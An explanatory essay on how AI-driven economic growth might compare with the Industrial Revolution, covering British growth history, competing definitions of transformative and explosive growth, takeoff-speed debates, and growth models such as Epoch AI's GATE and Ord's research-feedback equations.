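# When AI could bring growth on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and when its economic disruption becomes a concern

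## Economic growth before and after the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution was the shift from farming and handwork to factories, machines and coal power. It began in Britain in the second half of the 18th century and spread to other countries in western Europe and North America during the 19th. Living standards rose slowly before it, with long stretches of stagnation, and have kept rising since. Many economists and AI researchers think that artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once needed human thought, could change the economy as much in far less time. Some expect growth of 10 to 30% a year within a decade or so, while others expect 2 to 5%.

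### How economists measure growth

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a year. Dividing it by the population gives GDP per person, the usual measure of average living standards. For example, the economic historian Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, puts England's GDP in 1270 at £4.47 million and its population at 4.36 million, or a little over £1 per person in the money of the time.

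The growth rate is the percentage by which GDP, or GDP per person, rises in a year after adjusting for inflation. The two rates can differ a great deal. British GDP grew by 2.08% a year in the first half of the 19th century, but the population grew by 1.34%, so GDP per person rose by 0.74%.

Small differences in the growth rate matter because growth compounds. An economy's doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by its annual growth rate in percent, so an economy growing 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and one growing 2% a year doubles in about 35. The rule is slightly off at high rates, giving 2.3 years for an economy growing 30% a year when the actual doubling time is 2.6.

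Some forecasts of AI's effects give the size of the economy at a future date, and others give a growth rate. Either can mislead on its own. It is hard to judge a forecast of size without working out the annual growth it requires. Doubling output in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year, and output per hour in West Germany grew faster than that between 1950 and 1973. A tenfold rise in the same 15 years takes 16.6% a year, which no large economy has sustained. The effect of a growth rate depends on how long it lasts. One year at 16.6% makes an economy a sixth larger, whereas 1.3% a year for two centuries makes it more than 13 times as large.

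A total increase in GDP is easy to confuse with an annual growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, lists the figure 45% for two different studies in one table. In the first, by Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues, AI leaves US GDP up to 45% higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, which adds about 3.8 percentage points to growth each year. In the second, by the economist Robin Hanson, the economy grows by 45% every year, which would multiply output about 41 times in ten years.

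Economists also want to know where growth comes from. An economy can produce more because it has more workers or more capital (machines, buildings, software), or because it gets more out of the same workers and capital. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures the last of these, and economists find it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

Here α is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. The rest, 1 − α, goes to workers and is called the labour share. By a common convention it is about 60% in the United States, though the figure depends on how the self-employed are treated. *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2019) uses 60% for Britain between 1700 and 1830 and 75% for the years since 1973.

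In his figures for 1950 to 1973, for example, output grew by 3.36% a year. Capital grew by 4.36% a year and, with a weight of 0.275, contributed 1.20 percentage points. Hours worked fell by 0.38% a year and, with a weight of 0.725, subtracted 0.28 points. That leaves TFP growth of 2.44% a year. Because TFP growth is a remainder, it includes the effects of new technology and better organisation, as well as any errors in the other figures.

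### The record in Britain and the world

Britain has the longest continuous series. The table gives Broadberry's growth rates in percent a year, for England up to 1700, Great Britain from then to the 1850s, and the United Kingdom from 1870. The row for 1913 to 1950 is an average of three shorter periods, and the last column gives doubling times calculated with the rule of 70.

| Period | GDP | Population | GDP per person | Years to double GDP per person |
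|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1270s–1700 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 390 |
| 1700–1750s | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 370 |
| 1750s–1800s | 1.21 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 160 |
| 1800s–1850s | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.74 | 95 |
| 1870–1913 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 90 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 80 |
| 1950–1973 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 29 |
| 1973–1995 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 41 |
| 1995–2007 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 29 |
| 2007–2018 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 230 |

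England's GDP per person doubled between 1270 and 1700, according to *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues, 2015). Nearly all of that rise came in two half-centuries, one after the Black Death of 1348 and one after the Civil War of the 1640s. The population was falling in both periods, which left more land and tools for each person, but a country cannot keep getting richer this way.

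The evidence for the world as a whole is much thinner. Some country estimates go back to the year 1, but those for whole regions start only in 1820, according to Our World in Data (2025). For earlier centuries, economists often use population as a stand-in for output, reasoning that extra output in a farming economy mostly fed extra people. World population grew by about 0.6% a decade between 1200 and 1500, according to figures from the economist Michael Kremer used in *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021). At that rate, it would take more than a thousand years to double.

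*The Maddison Project* (2024) from the Groningen Growth and Development Centre, which describes the latest version of the main database of historical incomes, concludes that there were pockets of growth between 1700 and 1820, including Britain, but that the world economy accelerated only after 1820. From 1820 to 2020, average GDP per person in the world rose by 1,271%, or nearly fourteenfold, which is about 1.3% a year.

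All the early figures are reconstructions. Broadberry and colleagues estimated English farm output by multiplying crop areas by yields, using the accounts of medieval manors up to 1492 and the inventories of dead farmers' estates from 1553. Neither source covers the years between, so they estimated output for that period from prices and wages. They also assumed that housing and domestic service grew at the same rate as the population.

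Estimates for the 19th century are more reliable, but comparisons between countries can still depend on a single source. *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates*, from Capital as Power, reports that Britain and the United States had the same GDP per person until about 1870 in the Maddison data. With one more set of estimates added, Britain instead catches up with the United States from 1830 to 1870, then falls behind again.

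### Slow growth that did not stop

By modern standards, the British economy grew slowly during its Industrial Revolution. GDP per person rose by 0.44% a year in the second half of the 18th century and by 0.74% in the first half of the 19th, less than a third of the rate between 1950 and 1973. Growth was even a little slower than in the half-century after the Black Death and the half-century after the Civil War.

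Estimates of growth from 1801 to 1830 have fallen since the early 1980s, when the standard figures were 2.7% a year for output and 1.3% for total factor productivity (TFP). Crafts, using data that later researchers rebuilt from the output of each industry, puts output growth at 1.62% and TFP growth at 0.19%. The older estimate used a series adjusted for inflation with an unsuitable price index. Over thirty years, output multiplies by 2.2 at the old rate and by 1.6 at the new one.

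The new industries were a small part of the economy at first, and steam power took decades to spread. Crafts's figures for output per hour worked show how late the acceleration came:

| Period | Growth of output per hour (% a year) |
|---|---|
| 1760–1780 | −0.01 |
| 1780–1800 | 0.46 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.29 |
| 1830–1856 | 1.11 |
| 1856–1873 | 2.06 |

Estimates of hours worked are among the least reliable numbers in these accounts. Under one alternative series, output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800. The broad pattern of a slow start and faster growth by mid-century does not depend on which series is used, because total output also grew faster after 1830.

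Growth in this period was modest, but Broadberry finds the period important because setbacks were rare. Earlier economies grew in good decades and then lost the gains. Britain after 1700 had fewer and milder years of shrinking income, so small gains accumulated, even as the population grew fast. The economist Simon Kuznets treated this combination as the mark of modern growth, in contrast to earlier growth that came from having fewer people. The average Briton did not necessarily benefit early on, since wages stagnated for decades.

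The phrase "like the Industrial Revolution" can therefore suggest faster growth than Britain ever had. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) model an "Industrial Revolution-like" future in which AI raises growth in GDP per person to 4.1% a year by 2100. They call this consistent with historical industrial revolutions, but it is more than five times the British rate in the first half of the 19th century.

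### When productivity growth began

Bouscasse and colleagues try to date the start of growth in productivity, which is only one of many reasons output and income can rise. Nobody recorded total factor productivity (TFP) in medieval England, so they infer it from wages and population, which historians can measure fairly well over six centuries.

The reasoning starts from the fixed supply of land. When the number of workers rises, each has less land to work with and adds less to output, so the wage falls. When plague kills many workers, the wage rises. In logarithms the relation is

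w = φ − αl + a

where w is the real wage, l the number of workers, a productivity and φ a constant. The α in this equation measures how strongly wages fall as workers become more numerous; it is a different quantity from the capital share above. With w, l and α in hand, a is whatever is left over.

To find α, the three economists used the Black Death as a natural experiment, because it cut the population suddenly and for reasons unrelated to wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and got an α of 0.70, meaning that each 1% fall in the number of workers raised wages by about 0.7%.

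Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the population and wages rose. Then the population recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers would have earned more. During the 17th century, wages moved further and further above the level implied by the earlier relationship between wages and population.

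Their most likely date for the break is 1600, with a 60% probability that it came before 1640 and a 73% probability that it came before 1680. They estimate that productivity growth was zero before the break, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 (95% range 1 to 4%), and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860 (3 to 8%), or about 0.5% a year. Crafts, who worked from output rather than wages, estimates that TFP grew by 0.46% a year between 1830 and 1856.

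Every version of the model dated the start of productivity growth to 1600. The size of the later acceleration is less certain because it depends on how the model treats land. Coal and steam meant that energy no longer had to come from fields and forests, and Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that land's weight in production fell by about half between 1760 and 1860. When they held that weight constant, they estimated productivity growth after 1800 at 16% a decade instead of 5%. They favor the interpretation that much of the extra growth of the Industrial Revolution came from escaping a shortage of land.

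Zero productivity growth before 1600 is hard to reconcile fully with a doubling of GDP per person between 1270 and 1700. Some of the doubling fits, since the gains after the Black Death came from having fewer people and those after 1650 fall within the period of growing productivity. The years between are harder to explain, because in Broadberry's series GDP per person held steady from about 1400 to 1650 while the population recovered, and daily wages were falling for much of that time. An increase in days worked per year may explain some of the gap, since people who work more days can maintain their yearly output on a lower daily wage. Estimates of days worked do rise over the period, but historians dispute them.

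### Automation, augmentation and growth today

Machines can raise output in two ways, with very different consequences for workers. In automation, a machine does a task in place of a worker. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes one case, in which mechanised looms ruined the hand-loom weavers of Manchester. In augmentation, the worker still does the task and the machine helps. AI can do either for the same piece of work. A company may publish a machine's translation as it stands, or have a translator correct it, which lets the translator finish more pages in a day. Technologies also create new tasks, and Kishtainy's examples include the work of telephone operators and software designers.

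AI has so far made little visible difference to overall growth rates. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, projects world GDP growth of 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in each of the next two years, and credits part of this to the boom in AI investment (Xinhua, *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026*, 2026). It estimates that AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to yearly productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively.

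Rich countries grow more slowly than the world as a whole, because poorer ones can still catch up by adopting existing technology. The International Monetary Fund's July forecast for growth in advanced economies was 1.7% for 2026 and 1.8% for 2027 (summarised in Australian Industry Group, 2026). Growth in the G7 countries averaged 1.1% over the three years to late 2025, according to the Council of Economic Advisers. About 2% a year is a reasonable round figure for rich countries over the longer run. At that rate, an economy doubles in 35 years and grows tenfold in 116 years.

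## What "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" can mean

Income per person in rich countries already grows faster than it did in Britain during the Industrial Revolution. People who expect AI to have comparable effects therefore usually mean the same total rise in living standards in fewer years, the same jump in the growth rate, or an equally important change in how people live. A single growth path can meet some of these definitions more than ten years before it meets others.

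### The same speed, or the same total rise

The richest and most technologically advanced countries have grown faster since 1900 than Britain did during the Industrial Revolution, so hardly anyone uses the Industrial Revolution's speed as a threshold for AI. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, estimates these countries' growth per person at about 2% a year since 1900, more than twice Britain's rate in the first half of the 19th century.

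Matching the Industrial Revolution's total rise in fewer years would take faster annual growth. At Broadberry's rates, British GDP per person rose by about 80% between the 1750s and the 1850s, so AI that doubled output per person in 15 years, at 4.7% a year, would slightly exceed that century's rise. Rinehart (2024) similarly argues in *Transformative Growth with AI Is Likely. Explosive Growth Is Science Fiction* that a doubling of productivity would be groundbreaking and that AI can change the economy profoundly without extreme growth rates.

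The result depends heavily on which end date is used for the Industrial Revolution. If it includes everything since 1820, AI would have to match a fourteenfold increase in world GDP per person, which would require growth of about 19% a year over 15 years. Rinehart quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who compares ten years of growth at 20% to about 90 years of progress at 2%, enough time to go from covered wagons to rockets.

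### The same acceleration

Another approach is to compare how much growth sped up. In the historical series that Davidson uses, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% in 5000 BC, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 30%, the usual threshold for explosive growth.

World output would then double every two to three years instead of every 20 to 30. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), a shorter version of the same work, gives examples of what this would mean. Britain and the United States electrified their factories and homes between 1880 and 1950, which would have taken seven years at ten times the speed. Ten years of growth at 30% would multiply output by 13.8, almost exactly as much as world GDP per person grew between 1820 and 2020.

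In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) also look for a tenfold acceleration in growth, explicitly modeled on the Industrial Revolution. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses a slightly wider range of 20 to 30% annual growth.

The factor of ten depends on which figures we use. Growth in total British output rose from 0.22% a year before 1700 to 2.08% in the early 19th century, a factor of 9.5. Growth in output per person rose from 0.18% to 0.74%, a factor of about four. A fourfold increase from today's 2% would bring growth to only 8%. The older world figures are also uncertain. Davidson accepts that growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BC to 1500, in which case the step from 0.03% to 0.3% may never have happened.

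*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets a lower threshold, requiring AI to raise total factor productivity (TFP) growth to at least three to five times its historical average, according to a summary by Wladawsky-Berger (2025). If that average is 1.2% a year, the threshold is TFP growth of 3.6 to 6% a year.

TFP leaves out growth that comes from adding workers or machines, so an economy can meet the 30% threshold without meeting this one. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's models, output grows by more than 30% a year without any improvement in technology, because investors keep paying for more AI systems that do the work of people. If statisticians counted those systems as inputs, they would record explosive growth but no TFP growth.

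### Transformative AI

The most widely used term, transformative AI, originally had no growth rate attached. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets at least one of three conditions:

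- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at a cost similar to employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

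AI could meet the condition about jobs before it affected GDP, because the condition concerns what AI can do, and companies may take years to use it. AI could also be transformative without matching people at everything, so transformative AI differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.

Specifying jobs in 2016 is useful because people take up new tasks as machines take over old ones. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) point out in *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an earlier draft of their agenda, that machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of the tasks people did in 1800. So a threshold such as the investor Vinod Khosla's, AI that can do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs, means little unless it is tied to the tasks of a particular year.

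Readers can easily underestimate how large a change Karnofsky's phrase requires. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, writes that most people misunderstand the definition, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. He charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history, and the change after the Industrial Revolution was much larger than those around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

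*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets a similarly high bar. It concludes that even surveillance that might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments falls far short of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's third condition also mentions surveillance, but counts it only if it drives a transition on that scale. People who agree about what AI has done could therefore disagree about whether it was transformative.

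The term "transformative AI" has since acquired several other definitions. Cotra defines it by the growth range of 20 to 30%, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues define it by the threshold for TFP. Their 2024 draft also describes Karnofsky's transition as taking much less time than the earlier revolutions, a condition absent from his 2016 text. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2050" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the forecaster used.

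The draft also expresses doubt that any single measure has a sharp boundary, and proposes tracking many together, including computing power, wages, interest rates and labour's share of income.

### Christiano's test by doubling times

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test based on the order in which world output reaches faster doubling times. He predicts that output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over some eight-year period before it first doubles in two. Doubling in four years requires 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%. World output now doubles about every 25 years, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the debate about this prediction.

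Christiano calls this sequence a "slow takeoff", although it would include the fastest growth in history. He reasons that before anyone builds a very powerful technology, someone can usually build a slightly worse version that is still useful, so the economy should speed up in stages. Eliezer Yudkowsky objects that regulation could keep useful AI products off the market while more dangerous systems advance, which would make GDP a late warning sign.

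The Industrial Revolution was a slow takeoff by this test. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts searched estimates of world output for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period up to four times as long. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming, though the earliest estimates are sparse. It found no cases after 3000 BC.

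### One growth path and many dates

The following example, which is not a forecast, shows how much the choice of meaning matters. Suppose output grows by 2% in 2026, the growth rate then rises by two percentage points every year, and population stays constant.

| Year | Growth (%) | Output (2025 = 1) | What the economy has reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 1.02 | Growth per person above Britain's in 1800–1850 |
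| 2028 | 6 | 1.12 | Three times the 2026 rate of TFP growth |
| 2029 | 8 | 1.21 | A fourfold acceleration, as in British GDP per person |
| 2030 | 10 | 1.34 | Five times the 2026 rate of TFP growth |
| 2034 | 18 | 2.33 | Doubled output |
| 2035 | 20 | 2.80 | A tenfold acceleration, and the bottom of Cotra's range |
| 2036 | 22 | 3.42 | The first doubling within four years |
| 2040 | 30 | 8.89 | The 30% threshold for explosive growth |

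The TFP rows assume that hours worked stay constant, capital grows as fast as output and the labour share is 60%. TFP growth is then 0.6 times output growth, which is 1.2% in 2026, 3.6% in 2028 and 6% in 2030. If capital grew more slowly than output, TFP would have to grow faster to produce the same output path, and the economy would reach both thresholds sooner.

On this single path, the date of growth "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" therefore ranges from already past to 2040, depending on the definition, or to 2042 if the economy has to match the whole fourteenfold rise since 1820. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gives 9% or more a year as an example of noticeably faster world growth, and the economy passes that in 2030. It passes 15% a year, the threshold in a public bet on AI and growth, in 2033. If growth kept rising at the same pace, output would first double within one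 year in 2075, so this would be a very slow takeoff by Christiano's test.

In 2030 the economy is growing five times as fast as in 2026, but output is only a third higher than in 2025. Karnofsky's definition is not in the table, because AI could become able to do most jobs in any of these years, or in none of them.

### Catch-up growth, rebounds and local booms

According to official figures, China's economy grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades after 1980, multiplying output about 17 times. South Korea and Taiwan had long booms earlier. Such growth is many times faster than the Industrial Revolution's and matches even the fourteenfold total. It was arguably just as important to the people who lived through it. But it relied heavily on technology that richer countries had already developed, so it does not show that the technological frontier can advance that fast.

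Davidson separates world growth into growth at the frontier, catch-up growth and population growth. The growth rate of world output rose between 1900 and 1960 because more countries were catching up, while growth in output per person at the frontier stayed about the same. AI could also raise world growth by helping poorer countries catch up, and a threshold based on total world output would not distinguish that from faster progress at the frontier.

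A recovery can produce fast growth without leaving anyone better off than before the slump. An economy that shrinks by 25% and regains its old size the next year grows by 33% in that year. Erdil and Besiroglu exclude such rebounds by requiring world output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Their definition does not require the growth to last, however, and they consider a possibly temporary surge from rapid automation to be one way of meeting it. A single year of growth just over 30%, followed by a return to 2%, would satisfy the definition but fall far short of the fourteenfold rise since 1820.

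A boom in one country can also be misleading. Guyana's GDP grew by more than 60% in 2022, after it began producing oil offshore. Thresholds for world output avoid this problem, since Guyana is a tiny part of the world economy, but they can miss large changes too. If a country with a quarter of world output, roughly the share of the United States, grew by 30% while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world growth would be just under 10%. That would be far below the threshold for explosive growth, even though the world's largest economy was doubling every 2.6 years.

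### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP measures what people pay for, so it can miss benefits that cost nothing. If a family replaces a £30 lesson with a free AI tutor, GDP falls by £30 unless the family spends the money on something else, even if the child learns just as much. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* describes work by the economists Coyle and Poquiz on how GDP statistics systematically miss free digital goods and improvements in the quality of personalised services. Free medical advice or teaching could change many lives without bringing growth near 20%, and only a definition like Karnofsky's would include such a change.

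Statisticians can adjust for the quality of goods that people do buy. In a hedonic adjustment, they treat a product, such as a computer, as a set of characteristics and estimate how the price of the same characteristics changes. If people spend the same amount on computers that are twice as good, real output rises. AI is a difficult case because it improves so quickly. *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) estimates that AI, adjusted for quality, increases about twentyfold a year, while the spending that GDP records rises much more slowly.

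Even if statisticians could measure AI's quality perfectly, measured GDP growth would still depend on which year's prices they used. Suppose that AI services make up 1% of final spending in two successive years, that their quality-adjusted quantity rises twentyfold, and that nothing else in the economy changes. Valuing both years' output at the first year's prices gives GDP growth of 19%. Using the second year's prices, when AI is much cheaper, gives about 1%. The United States takes the geometric mean of the two growth factors (1.19 and 1.01), which gives growth of 9.6%.

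Erdil and Besiroglu partly deal with these problems by specifying who measures output. Their 30% threshold refers to output as statistical agencies record it, under conditions at least as good as those in today's richest economies, including regular updates for new products. This makes the threshold easier to check, but measured output still excludes what people receive for free.

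## The argument that automating work and research would make growth explosive

The case for explosive growth rests on two claims about AI that can do most human work. The first is that companies could build more of it whenever they had the money, so the number of workers would no longer limit output. The second is that AI could also do research, so technology would improve faster. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treated AI as the latest form of automation and showed that automating research could raise the growth rate or, under certain conditions, send output towards infinity in a finite time, called a singularity. Erdil and Besiroglu describe a later review by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, which covers models with results ranging from a moderate acceleration to a singularity.

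People who have examined the argument closely are uncertain about it. In a 2021 report, Davidson estimated a 30% probability of explosive growth this century, assuming developers build sufficiently advanced AI. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds at about even, or slightly better.

### Labour that companies can build

Growth models often describe output with an equation like this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

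Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, A is the level of productivity, and α is again capital's share of income, about 40% in the United States. If capital doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%, because each worker gets less out of each extra machine. If capital and labour both double, output doubles too.

Investment can double an economy's machines but not its workforce. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarises a review by Erdil and Besiroglu in *Explosive Growth from AI*. The summary describes labour as probably the only key input that cannot grow in line with the economy. AI that fully replaced workers would remove this limit. Extra output would pay for more chips and robots, which would produce more output, and this cycle would continue regardless of how fast the population grew.

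Cost could limit this growth. Epoch AI calculates that the effective workforce could grow by more than 10% a year if computing power cost no more than it did in 2023 and an AI worker needed about as much computation as a human brain. But nobody knows how much computation an AI would need to fully replace a worker. Physical jobs would also require robots, and a rush to buy chips could make them more expensive.

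Recent price trends favour the argument. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that the cost of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. He also cites an estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could soon be running. That figure is an upper bound that assumes cheap models, and many of these agents would be far from able to replace a worker.

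### How productive the capital would have to be

Even if machines did all the work, growth would not necessarily be fast. In the simplest model of such an economy, output is proportional to the capital stock, and

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Suppose people save and invest 25% of output, the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, and 5% of it wears out each year. A unit of capital then yields 1/3.5, or about 0.29, units of output a year, and growth is 0.25/3.5 − 0.05, or 2.1% a year, which is about rich countries' current growth rate.

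| Saving rate (%) | Yearly output per unit of capital | Depreciation (%) | Growth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.29 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 5 | 9.3 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 5 | 23.6 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 5 | 30 |
| 25 | 1.4 | 25 | 10 |
| 25 | 2.2 | 25 | 30 |

Saving more cannot bring growth to 30% by itself, because even an economy that invested all its output would grow by only 23.6%. At a normal saving rate, reaching 30% requires capital to produce output worth 1.4 times its own value every year, about five times as much as now. If the machines last only four years, as chips might, depreciation is 25% and capital has to produce 2.2 times its value.

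Some AI systems could plausibly reach such yields. A $70,000 computer that did work worth $100,000 a year would yield slightly more than 1.4. A robot that did work worth $50,000 a year would have to cost less than about $36,000 to yield more than 1.4. It could cost three times as much if it could work three shifts a day.

However, the whole capital stock, including houses, roads and power stations, has to meet this standard on average. If half of all capital continued to yield 0.29, the other half would have to yield 2.5. The first machines to do a job also compete with expensive human workers, but the price of the work would fall as more machines did it.

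Cheaper hardware would raise the yield, because each time the price of a machine halves, the same spending buys twice as much capacity. Going from 0.29 to 1.4 would take between two and three halvings in the price of capital in general. Chip prices may well fall that far quickly, but building prices have not.

Physical resources could also run short. Epoch AI considers this unlikely to prevent an acceleration, since energy use could in principle expand 1,000-fold and cities could cover about 100 times as much land. But these figures concern how far the economy could grow, and are little help in estimating how quickly people could build the power stations it would need.

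Better technology could make every kind of capital more productive. In standard models, a larger economy does more research, so doubling all inputs more than doubles output. If AI supplies the labour, growth speeds up as the economy expands. Much of the case for explosive growth therefore depends on AI improving technology as well as doing existing work.

### Land in the Industrial Revolution and labour today

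The Industrial Revolution is a partial precedent for an economy becoming less dependent on a scarce input. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that coal and steam roughly halved land's weight in British production. British land rents barely rose after 1750, even though a fast-growing population needed food and fuel from the same land, which supports the view that the economy had become less dependent on it. If AI can replace labour as coal replaced land, growth could accelerate again.

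A rough calculation suggests that becoming less dependent on land had a modest effect on Britain's yearly growth. If each 1% rise in the number of workers had still lowered wages by 0.7%, population growth of 1.34% a year in the early 19th century would have reduced British wages by 0.9% a year. With land half as important, the reduction would have been nearer 0.5%. The difference of around half a percentage point a year is large compared with growth at that time but tiny compared with growth of 30% a year.

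Replacing labour could have a larger effect than replacing land did. British employers who needed less land still needed workers, whose numbers could grow only as fast as the population. An economy that needed little land or labour could build nearly everything else it used.

So far there is little sign of this in national accounts. If companies were replacing workers with AI on a large scale, the labour share of income should have fallen, but it has not fallen much during the 2020s. AI could end the economy's dependence on labour only if AI services made up most of the economy and supplying them, from chip factories to data centres and electricity, required few workers. The growth of AI revenue is well documented, but there is little research on how much labour the supply chain uses.

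### Epoch AI's GATE model

The one-equation model above assumes that machines already do everything. GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) describes how an economy might reach that point. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain its main results in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

In GATE, investors pay for more AI chips, better chips and better algorithms. These investments let AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and it adds to the workforce on those tasks. The tasks are complements, with a default elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so a shortage of one limits the value of the others.

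Growth exceeds 20% a year in the default simulation once AI can do 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year once it can do somewhere between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho had expected such rates only much closer to full automation. Automating a third of tasks has a large effect because there are so many AI workers and people can move to the remaining tasks.

A modified version of the model adds obstacles to growth. AI companies capture only part of the value of their research and so invest less, investors are unsure whether AI will ever manage more than 30% of tasks, and workers who lose a task to AI cannot move to another. When AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is 12% a year, similar to the peak rates in East Asia in the 20th century. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

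GATE's near-term forecasts are implausible. It predicts growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. The OECD projects 3.3% for that year. GATE puts optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, which is 24% of world output and 50 times the $500 billion promised for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Allowing for uncaptured value and investors' doubts reduces this only to about 15% of world output.

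GATE's recommended investment is so large because full automation would let AI do the work for which people worldwide now earn about $50 trillion a year. Potlogea and Ho take the gap between recommended and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The gap could equally mean that investors know about obstacles missing from the model. Since investment drives growth in the model, a large error in the investment figure would also cast doubt on the growth projection.

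GATE leaves out the time companies need to adopt AI, the robots needed for manual work, and the market power of AI companies, all of which could slow growth. It also leaves out improvements in total factor productivity (TFP), which would speed growth up. GATE is more useful for showing that partial automation can have large effects than for predicting when they will occur.

Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether automation could be too gradual to cause a surge. The largest plausible gap in computation between AI that starts to matter economically and AI that can do everything is a factor of around ten billion. They think better hardware and algorithms could close this gap in less than forty years, and that automation over forty years would still make growth much faster. They consider the strongest reasons for doubt to be regulation, much slower automation, and difficulty getting AI to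 do what its users intend.

### When research by AI outruns harder ideas

Research could make growth accelerate even if the first AI workers were not especially productive. Whether it does depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

yearly improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

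A is the level of technology, L the number of researchers and δ a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate declines towards zero as A rises. Steady growth requires ever more researchers, and in the long run technology grows λ/β times as fast as their number. If λ is 1, β is 2 and the number of researchers rises by 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year. There is strong evidence that new ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that constant research effort produces slower and slower progress across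 industries from farming to semiconductors.

AI changes the equation because better AI software increases the number of researchers. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software and C for the computing power that runs it. The amount of AI labour is then C × A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Substituting this for L gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

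Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, even without more chips. Each time efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β.

For example, suppose λ is 0.8, β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year. Each doubling then takes 81% as long as the one before it, and infinitely many doublings fit into 5.3 years. If β is 1.1 instead, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, so progress slows.

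Nobody expects efficiency to become infinite, and Ord shows that the equation reaches a singularity only because it unrealistically treats improvement as continuous. Training a new AI system or building a chip factory takes time. If each round of improvement takes at least a month, only a finite number of rounds can happen in any period, and a singularity is impossible. Progress can still be faster than exponential, so this objection rules out infinite growth but not growth of 30% a year.

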